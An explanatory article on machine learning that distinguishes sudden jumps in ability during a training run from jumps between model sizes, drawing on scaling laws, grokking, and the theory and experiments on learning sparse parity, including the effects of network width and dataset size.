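# Sudden learning during training and sudden abilities across model scale

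## What is the difference between a jump during training and a jump between model sizes?

Researchers report sudden gains in neural networks' abilities both during training and between model sizes. During a single training run, a network can perform at chance on a task for thousands of updates and then master it within a few more. The standard laboratory example is learning the parity of a few hidden bits. Between finished models, a small one can fail a task that a larger one from the same developer handles well. People call both of these "emergence", and both plots show a flat line followed by a steep rise. But the horizontal axis is training time in one plot and model size in the other, so a finding about one kind of jump does not necessarily apply to the other.

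### The basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, $N$. The parameters start out random, and training changes them in small updates called steps. At each step, the training program measures the network's error on a batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to predict the next token. Its loss is its average error, where the error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training.

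Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses up. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for it. Running the network on one token costs about $2N$ operations, a multiplication and an addition per parameter, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes

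$$C \approx 6ND.$$

For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, that comes to about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

Average loss behaves very regularly as these quantities grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so long as data and training are not the bottleneck, and that this holds over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula in both size and training tokens:

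$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the added loss from having seen only $D$ tokens. If either $N$ or $D$ grows while the other stays fixed, the loss falls smoothly and levels off. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that performance on many individual tasks changes sharply, both across model scales and during training, even though the average changes smoothly.

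### One task as a surface

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues describes a surface, with model size and amount of training as the horizontal axes and loss as the height. For a single task, the height can instead be accuracy, written $A(N,t)$ for a model with $N$ parameters after $t$ tokens of training. Zhao (2026) takes a similar approach in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writing that "scale is not the only axis along which an ability can emerge". Zhao defines an ability as an average score over a stated set of questions for a stated sequence of models, which may vary in size, training time or something else.

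A training curve is a slice of the surface at fixed model size $N$, and each point on it is the same network at a different training time $t$. A training-time jump is a rapid rise along this curve.

A scaling plot shows several models, each only at the end of its training. If $T(N)$ is the training length, the total amount of training that the model with $N$ parameters received, the plot shows $A(N, T(N))$ against $N$ or against compute. A large difference between neighbouring models on this plot is a cross-scale jump.

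The table below gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for three models at four checkpoints each.

| Model size | 100 billion tokens | 200 billion | 300 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1 | 2 | 30 | 31 |
| 2 billion parameters | 2 | 3 | 49 | 50 |
| 4 billion parameters | 2 | 4 | 69 | 71 |

Accuracy jumps between 200 and 300 billion tokens in every row, but rises in fairly even steps down each column. Someone who had only the finished models would plot 31, 50 and 71 and see steady improvement with size, with no sign of the jump during training.

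Conversely, a jump can appear between model sizes without one during training. Suppose the smallest model scores 1, 1, 2 and 2 at successive checkpoints, the middle one scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the largest scores 18, 36, 54 and 71. The largest model improves by about the same amount at every checkpoint, so no model jumps during training. Yet the final scores are 2, 4 and 71, a large jump between the middle and largest models.

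If the developer had stopped the smallest model in the table at 200 billion tokens but trained the other two to 400 billion, the end points would be 2, 50 and 71. The difference in training length would account for almost all of the cross-scale jump between the first two models. Training the smallest model on another 100 billion tokens would have removed most of that jump.

Real models differ in how much data they are trained on relative to their size. Hoffmann and colleagues list 300 billion training tokens for both GPT-3 and Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, but 1.4 trillion for their own Chinchilla, which has only 70 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the ratios as between one and two tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and Gopher, and 20 for Chinchilla. Developers now deliberately go far above 20 when they want a small model that is cheap to run. Points from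 different developers on one chart can therefore be scattered across the surface.

Even a single developer's models may differ in training tokens as well as size. If every model gets the same number of tokens, the scaling plot follows a column of the table, where only size changes. If the developer follows the Chinchilla recipe, $T(N)$ is about $20N$, so larger models also train on more tokens and the plot runs diagonally. The recipe is a fixed ratio because the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the loss formula are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why the best number of tokens per parameter then barely changes with the compute budget.

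The points are also spaced differently. A researcher can easily save a checkpoint every thousand steps, but training a separate model for each point on a scaling plot is expensive, so neighbouring models are often several times apart in size. A sudden jump on a scaling plot therefore means only that the change happened somewhere between one trained model's size and the next.

### What counts as an emergent ability

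*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which established the term for language models, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On the paper's plots, where each point is a separate model, performance on such an ability stays near random up to some critical scale and then climbs well above random. For instance, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 models' scores stay close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute and then rise sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise comes at 68 billion parameters and $10^{23}$ operations.

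The one-line definition is broader than the way people use the term. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it doesn't mention suddenness or unpredictability, although both are important to the paper's claims. Taken literally, it would cover an ability that improved gradually with every increase in model size. (Researchers also dispute how much of the suddenness comes from the scoring rule.) The definition also leaves out training time. A model that learned addition in one burst and a model that learned it gradually over the whole run would give the same point on the chart if they finished at the same accuracy.

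Wei and colleagues plot compute on the horizontal axis in their main charts and parameters in an appendix. They note that the two versions have similar shapes because most model families scaled compute roughly in proportion to parameters. Training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training examples. Many families used the same $D$ for every model size, so $C$ is proportional to $N$, and switching between them on a logarithmic axis shifts the plot sideways without changing its shape. The similarity is therefore no evidence that using more compute to train longer would have had the same effect as using it to train larger models, since the length of training did not vary within these families.

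Gopher and Chinchilla are exceptions to the proportionality between parameters and compute, since Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar compute. Wei and colleagues list above-chance performance on MMLU, a test made of exam questions from many subjects, as emerging at 280 billion parameters in Gopher and at 70 billion in Chinchilla. The training compute listed for both is $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. So the apparent size threshold fell by a factor of four while the compute threshold stayed the same. The comparison is rough, because the two entries use slightly different selections of subjects and each family contains few sizes. Still, it shows that the parameter count at which an ability appears can depend heavily on how long the models were trained. Wei and colleagues similarly conclude that no single measure captures scale, and that emergence is probably best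 seen as depending on many correlated variables.

### Measuring the whole surface

To tell the two kinds of jump apart, researchers need checkpoints from models of several sizes, ideally with everything else held equal. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family of language models made for this purpose. All sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and the checkpoints are public. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) tracked one ability, retrieving earlier text word for word, in eight of these models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 18 checkpoints each. This gave 144 measurements, where a scaling plot would have had eight. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues used five sizes up to 410 million parameters, with ten separately initialised runs of each size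 and 154 checkpoints per run.

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not quite the same as a finished model from a shorter run, so a grid of checkpoints differs slightly from a grid of finished models. Developers usually shrink the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, on a schedule that ends when the run is due to end. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss is lowest when the schedule matches the number of training tokens, so a checkpoint taken well before the end of its schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ended there. They think earlier work that ignored this underestimated the value of training smaller models on more data. In the invented example of the model stopped at 200 billion tokens, a run planned for that length might have scored a little better than the 2 per cent in the table. Average loss doesn't show how far the schedule moves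 the moment of a jump on a single task.

### Grokking

A third phenomenon, grokking, often comes up in the same discussions. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave this name to a network's late jump from memorising to generalising. They trained a small network of about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic on the remainders 0 to 96, using half of all the possible equations and keeping the rest as a test. The network answered the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. On the test equations, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get them right.

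Grokking is clearly not a jump between model sizes, since the network's size never changes. Whether it belongs with other jumps during training is less clear. It happens within one run, and Zhao treats it as the standard example of an ability emerging with training time. Baherwani and colleagues separate it from abrupt learning, and their distinction is more useful. In the abrupt learning they study, the training loss is stuck and then drops, whereas in grokking the training loss has already converged and the sudden improvement is on examples outside the training set. In their main experiments on parity in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) give the network fresh random examples at every step, so it has no fixed set to memorise. It fails on old and new examples alike and then succeeds on both. Grokking appears only in their separate experiments with small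 samples.

The delay in grokking depends on training repeatedly on scarce data. On one task, Power and colleagues found that when the network had just enough data to learn from, removing a further 1 per cent of the data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger datasets, the training and test curves moved more closely together. Large language models have mostly trained on plentiful data with little repetition. Hoffmann and colleagues used fewer tokens than their corpus contained, so they could treat the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. In that setting, a long delay between learning the training data and generalising is unlikely. Barez and colleagues report that general-purpose language models have shown behaviour conceptually similar to grokking. They add that the two settings differ in dataset size, weight decay (which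 steadily pulls the parameters towards zero) and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale pre-training.

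## Why does a network learning sparse parity make no visible progress and then succeed suddenly?

Sparse parity is a good test case for sudden jumps during training because a network can be well on its way to the answer and still score 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Barak and colleagues trained networks of fixed size on the task and worked out mathematically what changes inside them while the score stays flat.

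### The task

In $(n,k)$-parity, each input is a string of $n$ random signs, +1 or −1, and only $k$ of the positions matter. The label is the product of the signs at those positions, so it is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. The training data include the inputs and labels but don't identify which positions matter. For example, if $n = 6$ and the relevant positions are 1, 3 and 4, the input (−1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1) has the label (−1)(−1)(+1) = +1.

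A learner that guesses positions 1, 3 and 5 has two of the three right. Multiplying its prediction by the true label shows how often they match:

$$(x_1x_3x_5)(x_1x_3x_4) = x_4x_5,$$

because any sign squared is 1. The product is +1 when prediction and label agree. Since $x_4$ and $x_5$ are independent random signs, that happens exactly half the time. A guess of 2, 5 and 6, with nothing right, also scores exactly half. In general, writing $\chi_S$ for the product of the signs at the positions in a set $S$, the average over all inputs is

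$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)] = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S' = S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Different parities are uncorrelated, so the accuracy of a wrong guess carries no hint about which of its positions are correct.

The difficulty is the computation needed to find the hidden positions, not a shortage of data. With 50 inputs and 3 hidden positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so twenty examples are usually enough to identify the right one.

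### How much computation the task needs

For methods like gradient descent there is a proved lower bound. It applies to the statistical query model, in which a learner never sees individual examples. Instead it asks for the average of some function over the data and gets an answer that is accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. Because parities are uncorrelated with one another, any one function can have a correlation of $\tau$ or more with at most $1/\tau^2$ of them. An answer therefore rules out at most about $1/\tau^2$ candidates, and a learner that makes $T$ queries needs

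$$T/\tau^2 \geq \Omega(n^k),$$

where $\Omega(n^k)$ means at least some constant times $n^k$. The bound rests on no unproved assumption, but it covers only learners of this kind. Gradient descent is essentially one of them, since a gradient is an average over data, unless its gradients are unusually precise.

Outside the model, parity without noise is easy to learn. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, finds the hidden positions from about $n$ examples in about $n^3$ steps. This method fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong. Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that the number of steps every algorithm then needs is $n$ raised to a power that grows in proportion to $k$. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the best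 known algorithm takes about $n^{ck}$ steps for a constant $c$ below 1, which is faster than trying every set of $k$ positions and consistent with the conjecture.

Cryptographers rely on a related assumption about noisy parities that need not be sparse. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats the theoretical basis for that assumption as a central open question. Such conjectures can fail, as in the case covered by *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about OpenAI's refutation of a 1999 hypothesis that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is a different problem from noisy parity, but the refutation is a good reason not to present the noisy-parity conjecture as proven, like the statistical-query theorem.

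### What the networks did

Ordinary training does surprisingly well by this standard. Barak and colleagues trained about a hundred million small models. Their main grid covered 10, 20 and 30 inputs with 2, 3 or 4 hidden positions, batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions. They tested fifteen network configurations on this grid. Some were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units. Others used a neuron with an unusual response curve, such as a sine wave. One was a PolyNet, which multiplies $k$ weighted sums of the inputs.

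In every combination, at least a fifth of 25 runs reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps with at least one of four learning rates. That is a low threshold, but success rates were much higher with large enough batches. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also learned the task, but less reliably. They needed batches of at least 16 and Adam, a more elaborate optimiser.

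In almost all of the configurations, the error plateaued for a long time and then fell rapidly. The number of steps to success grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ was a small constant that depended on the network. This is $n^{O(k)}$, the same general form as the lower bound. But this pattern comes from small problems, and the exponent was larger for larger $n$, so the fitted curves are a poor guide to how long a network would take with thousands of inputs.

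### Why it isn't luck

A flat curve followed by sudden success looks like the result of random guessing. Guessing sets of $k$ positions at random would also take about as long as training does, since there are on the order of $n^k$ possible sets for fixed $k$.

But if each random guess had the same chance of success, whatever that chance was, about 7 per cent of runs would finish within a tenth of the median time, or nearly 70,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished in far less than the median time, though some took far longer.

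Training runs that started from the same initial weights but used different random examples had similar loss curves and finishing times, whereas runs with different initial weights finished at different times. The initial weights therefore determined most of the variation before the network had seen any data, which is hard to reconcile with a search that depends on chance during training.

The dependence on $k$ is also hard to reconcile with the random-search account. Nothing in the starting weights favours functions of only a few inputs. The chance that a random network is already close to a correct solution shrinks exponentially with $n$, so a random search over weights should take something like $2^n$ steps. Searching over small sets of inputs directly would avoid this, but one would then have to explain why training searches that way. Widening the network also doesn't speed up learning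 the way that running more searches in parallel would speed up a random search.

Barak and colleagues thought from the start that the network was very unlikely to be carrying out something like Gaussian elimination, and their experiments with noisy labels are strong evidence against it. They trained networks with 100 hidden units on 50 inputs and 3 hidden positions, and flipped up to 49 per cent of the labels at random. The networks still learned the parity, although more slowly, whereas Gaussian elimination fails with far less noise.

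### The signal in the gradient

If the network is not searching at random, the gradient must contain some information about the hidden positions. Barak and colleagues locate this information using a single ReLU neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. All the weights start at 1. The neuron is trained with the correlation loss, which is minus the label times the output.

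An example with label $y$ contributes $-y x_i$ to the gradient for weight $i$ when the sum is positive, and nothing when it is negative. The product $y x_i$ is a parity. If $i$ is one of the hidden positions, $x_i$ cancels the $x_i$ in $y$, leaving the parity of the other $k-1$ hidden positions. If $i$ is irrelevant, $x_i$ adds a factor, giving a parity of $k+1$ positions. The average gradient for each weight is therefore, up to sign, the correlation between a parity and the neuron's on-off switch.

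The switch is on when most of the inputs are +1, so it is a version of the majority function, for which mathematicians have exact formulas. Majority correlates more strongly with small parities than with large ones, and the ratio between the two sizes of gradient is

$$\frac{n-k}{k-1}.$$

With 51 inputs and 4 hidden positions, this comes to about 16. The four relevant weights receive gradients sixteen times as large as the others before the network has learned anything. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap, because these correlations are the Fourier coefficients of the switch function. (The example needs an even $k$. For odd $k$, both correlations are zero by symmetry, and the neuron needs a bias, a constant added to its sum, to break the symmetry.)

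The earlier point about partial credit applies to guesses that are themselves parities, which have zero correlation with every other parity. A neuron that adds up all the inputs is not a parity, and it correlates very slightly with many parities at once.

But the signal is extremely weak. In the case with 51 inputs, the average gradient at a relevant weight is about 0.001 in size, while a single training example contributes 0, +1 or −1. It takes nearly 400,000 examples to average the noise down to the size of the signal. The gap shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and the number of examples needed to detect a signal grows as the inverse square of the signal's size, so detecting the gap takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples. Computing a neuron's gradient on each example takes about $n$ operations, so the total is about $n^k$, as in the lower bound.

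For a complete two-layer ReLU network, Barak and colleagues prove that training succeeds if $k$ is even, the starting weights are random signs and the batch size is about $n^k$. With batches that large, the hidden positions stand out after a single step. The proof leaves much of the experimental result unexplained, because training also succeeded with other starting weights and with batches as small as one example. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, later proved that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can learn sparse parity from about $n^{k-1}$ examples. Their network needs about $2^k$ neurons, up to a constant factor in the exponent, regardless of the number of inputs.

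A network can also plateau without being stuck in a bad local minimum, a point from which every small change makes the loss worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers the parity of all $n$ inputs in a network built as a binary tree, and proves that no local minima of the kind it studies obstruct training. Parities are still hard for gradient descent in this setting, since a slope that leads to the answer helps little if it is too slight to detect without a lot of computation.

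### What changes during the plateau

With small batches, each weight moves roughly like a random walk, but the relevant weights also have a slight, steady drift. Over $t$ steps, the drift grows in proportion to $t$ while the random part grows only as $\sqrt{t}$, so the drift eventually becomes larger.

Barak and colleagues looked for hidden progress by plotting the weights of a single sine-wave neuron throughout training. The relevant weights gradually separated from the irrelevant ones while loss and accuracy stayed flat. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all of the irrelevant ones. The greatest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value also showed progress during the plateau. Its path was clearly different from what random walks without drift would produce.

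In problems small enough to average over every possible input, they also measured the Fourier gap itself during training and found that it tended to grow. Their theorems don't explain this growth because the analysis of ReLU networks uses the gradient at the starting weights.

These measurements are better evidence against random search than for any particular mechanism. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any quantity, computed from the state of training, that helps to predict when the network will succeed. They point out that this definition is easy to satisfy, since even the number of sets tried so far would qualify for a program that tries every set in alphabetical order. The steady movement of the relevant weights shows that the network is accumulating something useful, but the argument that the Fourier gap drives this accumulation rests mainly on the mathematics.

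### A case with an exact solution

The disjoint-PolyNet of Barak and colleagues is a simplified network whose plateau length can be calculated. Its inputs form $k$ equal blocks of $n' = n/k$ inputs, with exactly one relevant input in each. The network computes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the $k$ sums. Suppose it trains on the correlation loss with the exact average gradient and infinitesimally small steps, so that training is deterministic.

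The average gradient for every irrelevant weight is then zero, and those weights never move. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If they all start at the same value $v$, they stay equal, and

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}.$$

For $k = 3$ this is $dv/dt = v^2$, which means that $1/v$ falls at a constant rate of 1. Starting from $v = 1$,

$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}.$$

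The weight doubles by $t = 0.5$, reaches 10 at $t = 0.9$ and becomes infinite at $t = 1$, when the error reaches zero.

The error at any earlier time depends on how $v$ compares with the contribution from the irrelevant inputs. Let all of their weights be 1 as well. Within a block, the irrelevant inputs add up to some random total. If that total is smaller in size than $v$, the block's sum has the sign of the relevant input, as it should. If it is larger, the sign is a coin flip. A coin flip in even one block makes the sign of the whole product random. So if $p$ is the probability that the irrelevant total is smaller than $v$, the error is

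$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,p^3.$$

The error falls to 49 per cent when $p^3$ reaches 0.02, which requires $p$ to be about 0.27. The irrelevant total is approximately normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{n'}$, so it lies within $0.347\sqrt{n'}$ of zero with probability 0.27. The network therefore reaches 49 per cent error when $v \approx 0.347\sqrt{n'}$. With blocks of 100 inputs, that means $v \approx 3.5$ and $t \approx 0.71$, although an exact count gives $t \approx 0.67$ because the total can only be odd. With blocks of 10,000, $v \approx 35$ and $t \approx 0.97$.

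The table follows the case with 10,000 inputs per block.

| Share of the time to blow-up | Relevant weight $v$ | Error, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.00 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.97 |
| 0.971 | 35 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 7 |

The weight follows the same smooth formula throughout, including at $t = 0.97$, and has already grown tenfold by $t = 0.9$. The jump appears because the weight grows faster as it gets larger, and because the error hardly changes until $v$ is comparable with the noise from thousands of irrelevant inputs. The average correlation loss is $-v^3$, so it falls from −1 to −1,000 by $t = 0.9$. But the network's individual outputs are then typically about a million in size, positive or negative, so detecting the change would take roughly a million examples.

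Theorem 6 of Barak and colleagues is the general version of this calculation. If $T(\epsilon)$ is the time at which the error first falls to $\epsilon$, then for $k \geq 3$

$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)} \geq 1 - O\!\left((n')^{1-k/2}\right).$$

For $k = 3$, the share of time left after the plateau shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n'}$. In the worked example, making the blocks a hundred times longer cuts this share from 29 to 2.9 per cent. With four hidden positions, the same calculation leaves only about 4 per cent even for blocks of 100. The full theorem allows random starting weights if the product of the relevant weights is positive, which happens half the time. Under the same condition, a separate theorem guarantees that ordinary gradient descent on random batches of any size succeeds within about $(n')^{2k-1}$ steps. That exponent is nearly double the one in the lower bound, so the guarantee is probably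 loose.

The plateau depends on the network and the optimiser as well as the task. Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units that raise their summed inputs to the power $k$. With large batches, the error fell steadily from the start. They do not know why ReLU networks behave differently. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that a two-layer network learning sparse parity goes through a long plateau in test error with plain gradient descent, but not with the paper's modified optimiser.

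Model size is constant in all of these training curves, so the jump in the table doesn't show whether a network with ten times as many parameters would escape sooner, later or at the same time. The disjoint-PolyNet has exactly one weight per input, so there is no larger or smaller version to compare on the same task. Its escape time depends on $n'$ and $k$, which both describe the problem.

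## Does a larger network learn sparse parity sooner?

A researcher can enlarge a two-layer network without changing the task by adding hidden units, or neurons. The number of hidden units is the network's width. Extra width could make the solution to sparse parity expressible, meaning that some setting of the weights computes the parity. It could also shorten the plateau or raise the share of runs that succeed at all. Any of these effects could produce a plot of final accuracy against size with small networks at 50 per cent and larger ones at 100, but researchers can distinguish them with experiments on parity.

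### How small can the network be?

Very few neurons are enough to compute a sparse parity. Barak and colleagues note that a two-layer ReLU network needs a width of at least $k$, the number of hidden positions. For $k = 3$, three neurons suffice. Let $s$ be the sum of the three relevant inputs, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. The corresponding labels are −1, +1, −1 and +1, and the network

$$f(s) = -1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(s+3) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

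gives the right answer in all four cases. The irrelevant inputs have zero weight, so the same three neurons work with 10 inputs or 10,000. With 40 inputs, the whole network has 127 parameters: 120 input weights, three output weights and four constants.

The capacity floor, the smallest size at which a network can learn a task given unlimited training, is therefore at least three neurons here. A network with ten or a hundred neurons is large enough to represent the solution, so if it fails, the cause must be something other than capacity.

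The minimum network size, measured in parameters, also depends on the network's design. In a two-layer network, every neuron has a weight for every input, so the parameter count grows at least in proportion to $n$. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity of two hidden positions with far fewer trainable parameters, whose number grows only as a power of the logarithm of $n$. The transformer has two attention heads, components that compute how much weight each position in a sequence gives to the others. Under the proof's assumptions, a single gradient step brings the loss close to zero.

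### Fresh data at every step

To test the effect of width beyond this minimum, Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks on parities of three hidden positions among 40 inputs. They used widths from 1 to about 3 million, with 1,000 runs at each width, and repeated the comparison with 30 and 50 inputs. Every training step used new random examples.

Networks with a width of one or two are too small to compute the parity, so Barak and colleagues counted 55 per cent accuracy as success for these. Beyond a modest width, the time to success levelled off. Multiplying the number of neurons by $r$ did not make training $r$ times faster. The extra neurons mainly made the time to success more consistent between runs.

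Even the widest networks had to go through a plateau. There are 9,880 ways to choose three positions out of 40, so these networks had about 300 neurons for every possible answer. If each neuron were an independent guess, such a network would almost certainly contain the right one from the start.

Adding neurons doesn't shorten the slow drift of the relevant weights, because that drift has to build up within each neuron separately. While the network's output is still close to zero, the gradient for a neuron's input weights depends on the data, on which inputs activate that neuron and on its output weight, but hardly at all on the other neurons. Adding neurons also doesn't average out the sampling noise, because they all train on the same batches, and two neurons with identical weights would receive identical gradients.

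The network should therefore succeed at about the time its fastest neurons do, and how much width helps depends on how widely the neurons' times vary. Suppose that a single neuron takes 1,000 steps on average. If it were guessing at random, with the same small chance of success at every step, the fastest of 100 neurons would need only about 10 steps. But if the times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 steps, the fastest of 100 would need about 750 and the fastest of 10,000 about 615. A hundredfold increase in width would save less than a fifth of the time. The fastest time would also vary less from run to run, as it did in the experiment. (These numbers are invented, and real neurons are not fully independent.)

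Widening a network can even slow its learning unless the researcher adjusts the learning rate and output scale to match. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) tests a three-layer network learning a quadratic polynomial. With suitable scaling, the loss curves agreed closely across widths, including the small fluctuations between batches. Under standard scaling, narrower networks learned features faster, and wider ones approached the lazy regime, in which the first-layer weights barely move. That would seriously hinder learning sparse parity, where the relevant weights have to grow. Comparing widths at a single learning rate can therefore confound the effect of having more neurons with the effect of each neuron moving less.

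### A fixed dataset

With fresh data, a network can make up for a weak signal by training longer. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) largely removed that option by giving the network a fixed set of $m$ examples to reuse.

In the earlier example with 51 inputs and 4 hidden positions, detecting the signal took nearly 400,000 examples. Training on fresh data in batches of 32 provides that many in 12,500 steps. With a fixed set of 10,000 examples, the noise is about six times as large as the signal, and repeating the examples doesn't reduce it.

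Edelman and colleagues extend the statistical query bound to cover several resources at once. Let $r$ be the number of parameters (not neurons, in this formula), $T$ the number of steps and $\tau$ the error allowed in each entry of the gradient, scaled so that the network's own derivatives are at most 1. If

$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\delta} \leq \frac12\binom{n}{k},$$

then for at least one parity, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the first $T$ steps of training do not depend on the hidden positions at all. In other words, the probability of making any progress on that parity is at most $2rT/(\tau^2\binom{n}{k})$. Since about $1/\tau^2$ examples are enough to reach precision $\tau$, more parameters, more steps, more data or a willingness to accept more failed runs can each help to satisfy the bound.

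For 40 inputs and 3 hidden positions, the right-hand side is half of 9,880, or 4,940. Even with $\tau = 1$, the 127-parameter network meets the bound after only 39 steps. The bound grows with the number of possible parities, which is about 331 million for 300 inputs and 4 hidden positions. But it is only a necessary condition, so it does not establish whether a network with twice the parameters will learn in half the time. In the experiment with fresh data, extra width clearly did not reduce training time at that rate.

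Edelman and colleagues carried out about 200,000 training runs on a grid of dataset sizes, from 100 to a million examples, and network widths, from 10 to 100,000 neurons. The networks were trained on parities of 3 or 4 positions among 50 to 300 inputs. Each cell of the grid had 50 runs of 100,000 steps. A run counted as successful if its error on 10,000 held-out examples fell to 10 per cent or less.

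Here a threshold in width did appear. At some dataset sizes, none of the narrow networks succeeded and all of the wide ones did, with the same data and number of steps. Wider networks could succeed with smaller datasets, so the threshold depended on the amount of data. They also needed fewer steps. Across the whole grid, making a network wider never lowered its success rate by more than chance would explain, even though a wide network has much more capacity to memorise its training examples.

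More data generally allowed narrower networks to succeed, but at some widths the success rate rose, fell and then recovered as the dataset grew. Edelman and colleagues don't explain this dip, though they found that its location was sensitive to weight decay. Near the smallest workable dataset size, networks also took many more steps to succeed, and some showed grokking. Two scaling plots of the same task could therefore show the threshold at quite different widths if they used different dataset sizes or training lengths.

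### Lottery tickets

Edelman and colleagues attribute the threshold to some neurons starting with much more useful weights than others. They call these neurons lottery tickets, after an earlier idea that a large network contains small parts that happen to be well placed to learn.

They analyse networks in which each neuron starts with $s$ weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If the $s$ inputs with weight 1 include all $k$ relevant ones, the neuron needs about $s^{k-1}$ examples to detect the relevant inputs, instead of about $n^{k-1}$. The chance that a given neuron starts this way is roughly $(s/n)^k$.

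Take 100 inputs, 4 hidden positions and neurons that start with 21 connections. About one neuron in 655 covers all four relevant inputs, and it needs roughly a hundred times fewer examples than a fully connected one. The probability that a network contains at least one such neuron rises quickly with width:

| Width | Chance of at least one lucky neuron, per cent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 14 |
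| 1,000 | 78 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9 |

If the dataset is large enough for a lucky neuron and too small for the others, the success rate should rise with width in about this way. Every network in the table is large enough to express the parity. The narrow ones fail because they probably don't contain a neuron that can find it from so little data. With enough data, ordinary neurons would also succeed and the threshold would disappear. (The full proof needs several lucky neurons with suitable constants, so the real widths are larger.)

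The number of starting connections determines the trade-off between data and width. When $s$ is a fixed share of $n$, the required width doesn't depend on $n$, but the number of examples grows roughly as $n^{k+1}$. When $s$ stays constant, about $n^2 \log n$ examples are enough, but the width must be about $n^k$. These guarantees hold for even $k$ and a version of gradient descent with specially chosen settings. Edelman and colleagues saw similar trade-offs in ordinary training, both with standard random weights and with neurons that started with two connections each. They acknowledge that neither the theory nor the grid is precise enough to determine the exact relation between width and the smallest workable dataset.

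Edelman and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a smaller experiment. They trained a network of 100 neurons, each starting with two connections, on a parity of 5 positions among 50 inputs. They then kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, reset those weights to their starting values and trained the neurons again on different random examples. The five neurons began with a high error and then learned quickly, but most sets of five neurons with newly drawn starting weights did not. The five neurons' advantage was therefore already present in their starting weights, which is good evidence for the lottery-ticket account in networks with sparse starting weights. It is weaker evidence for networks with standard starting weights, where every neuron is connected to every input and the mathematics is harder.

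### Many parities at once

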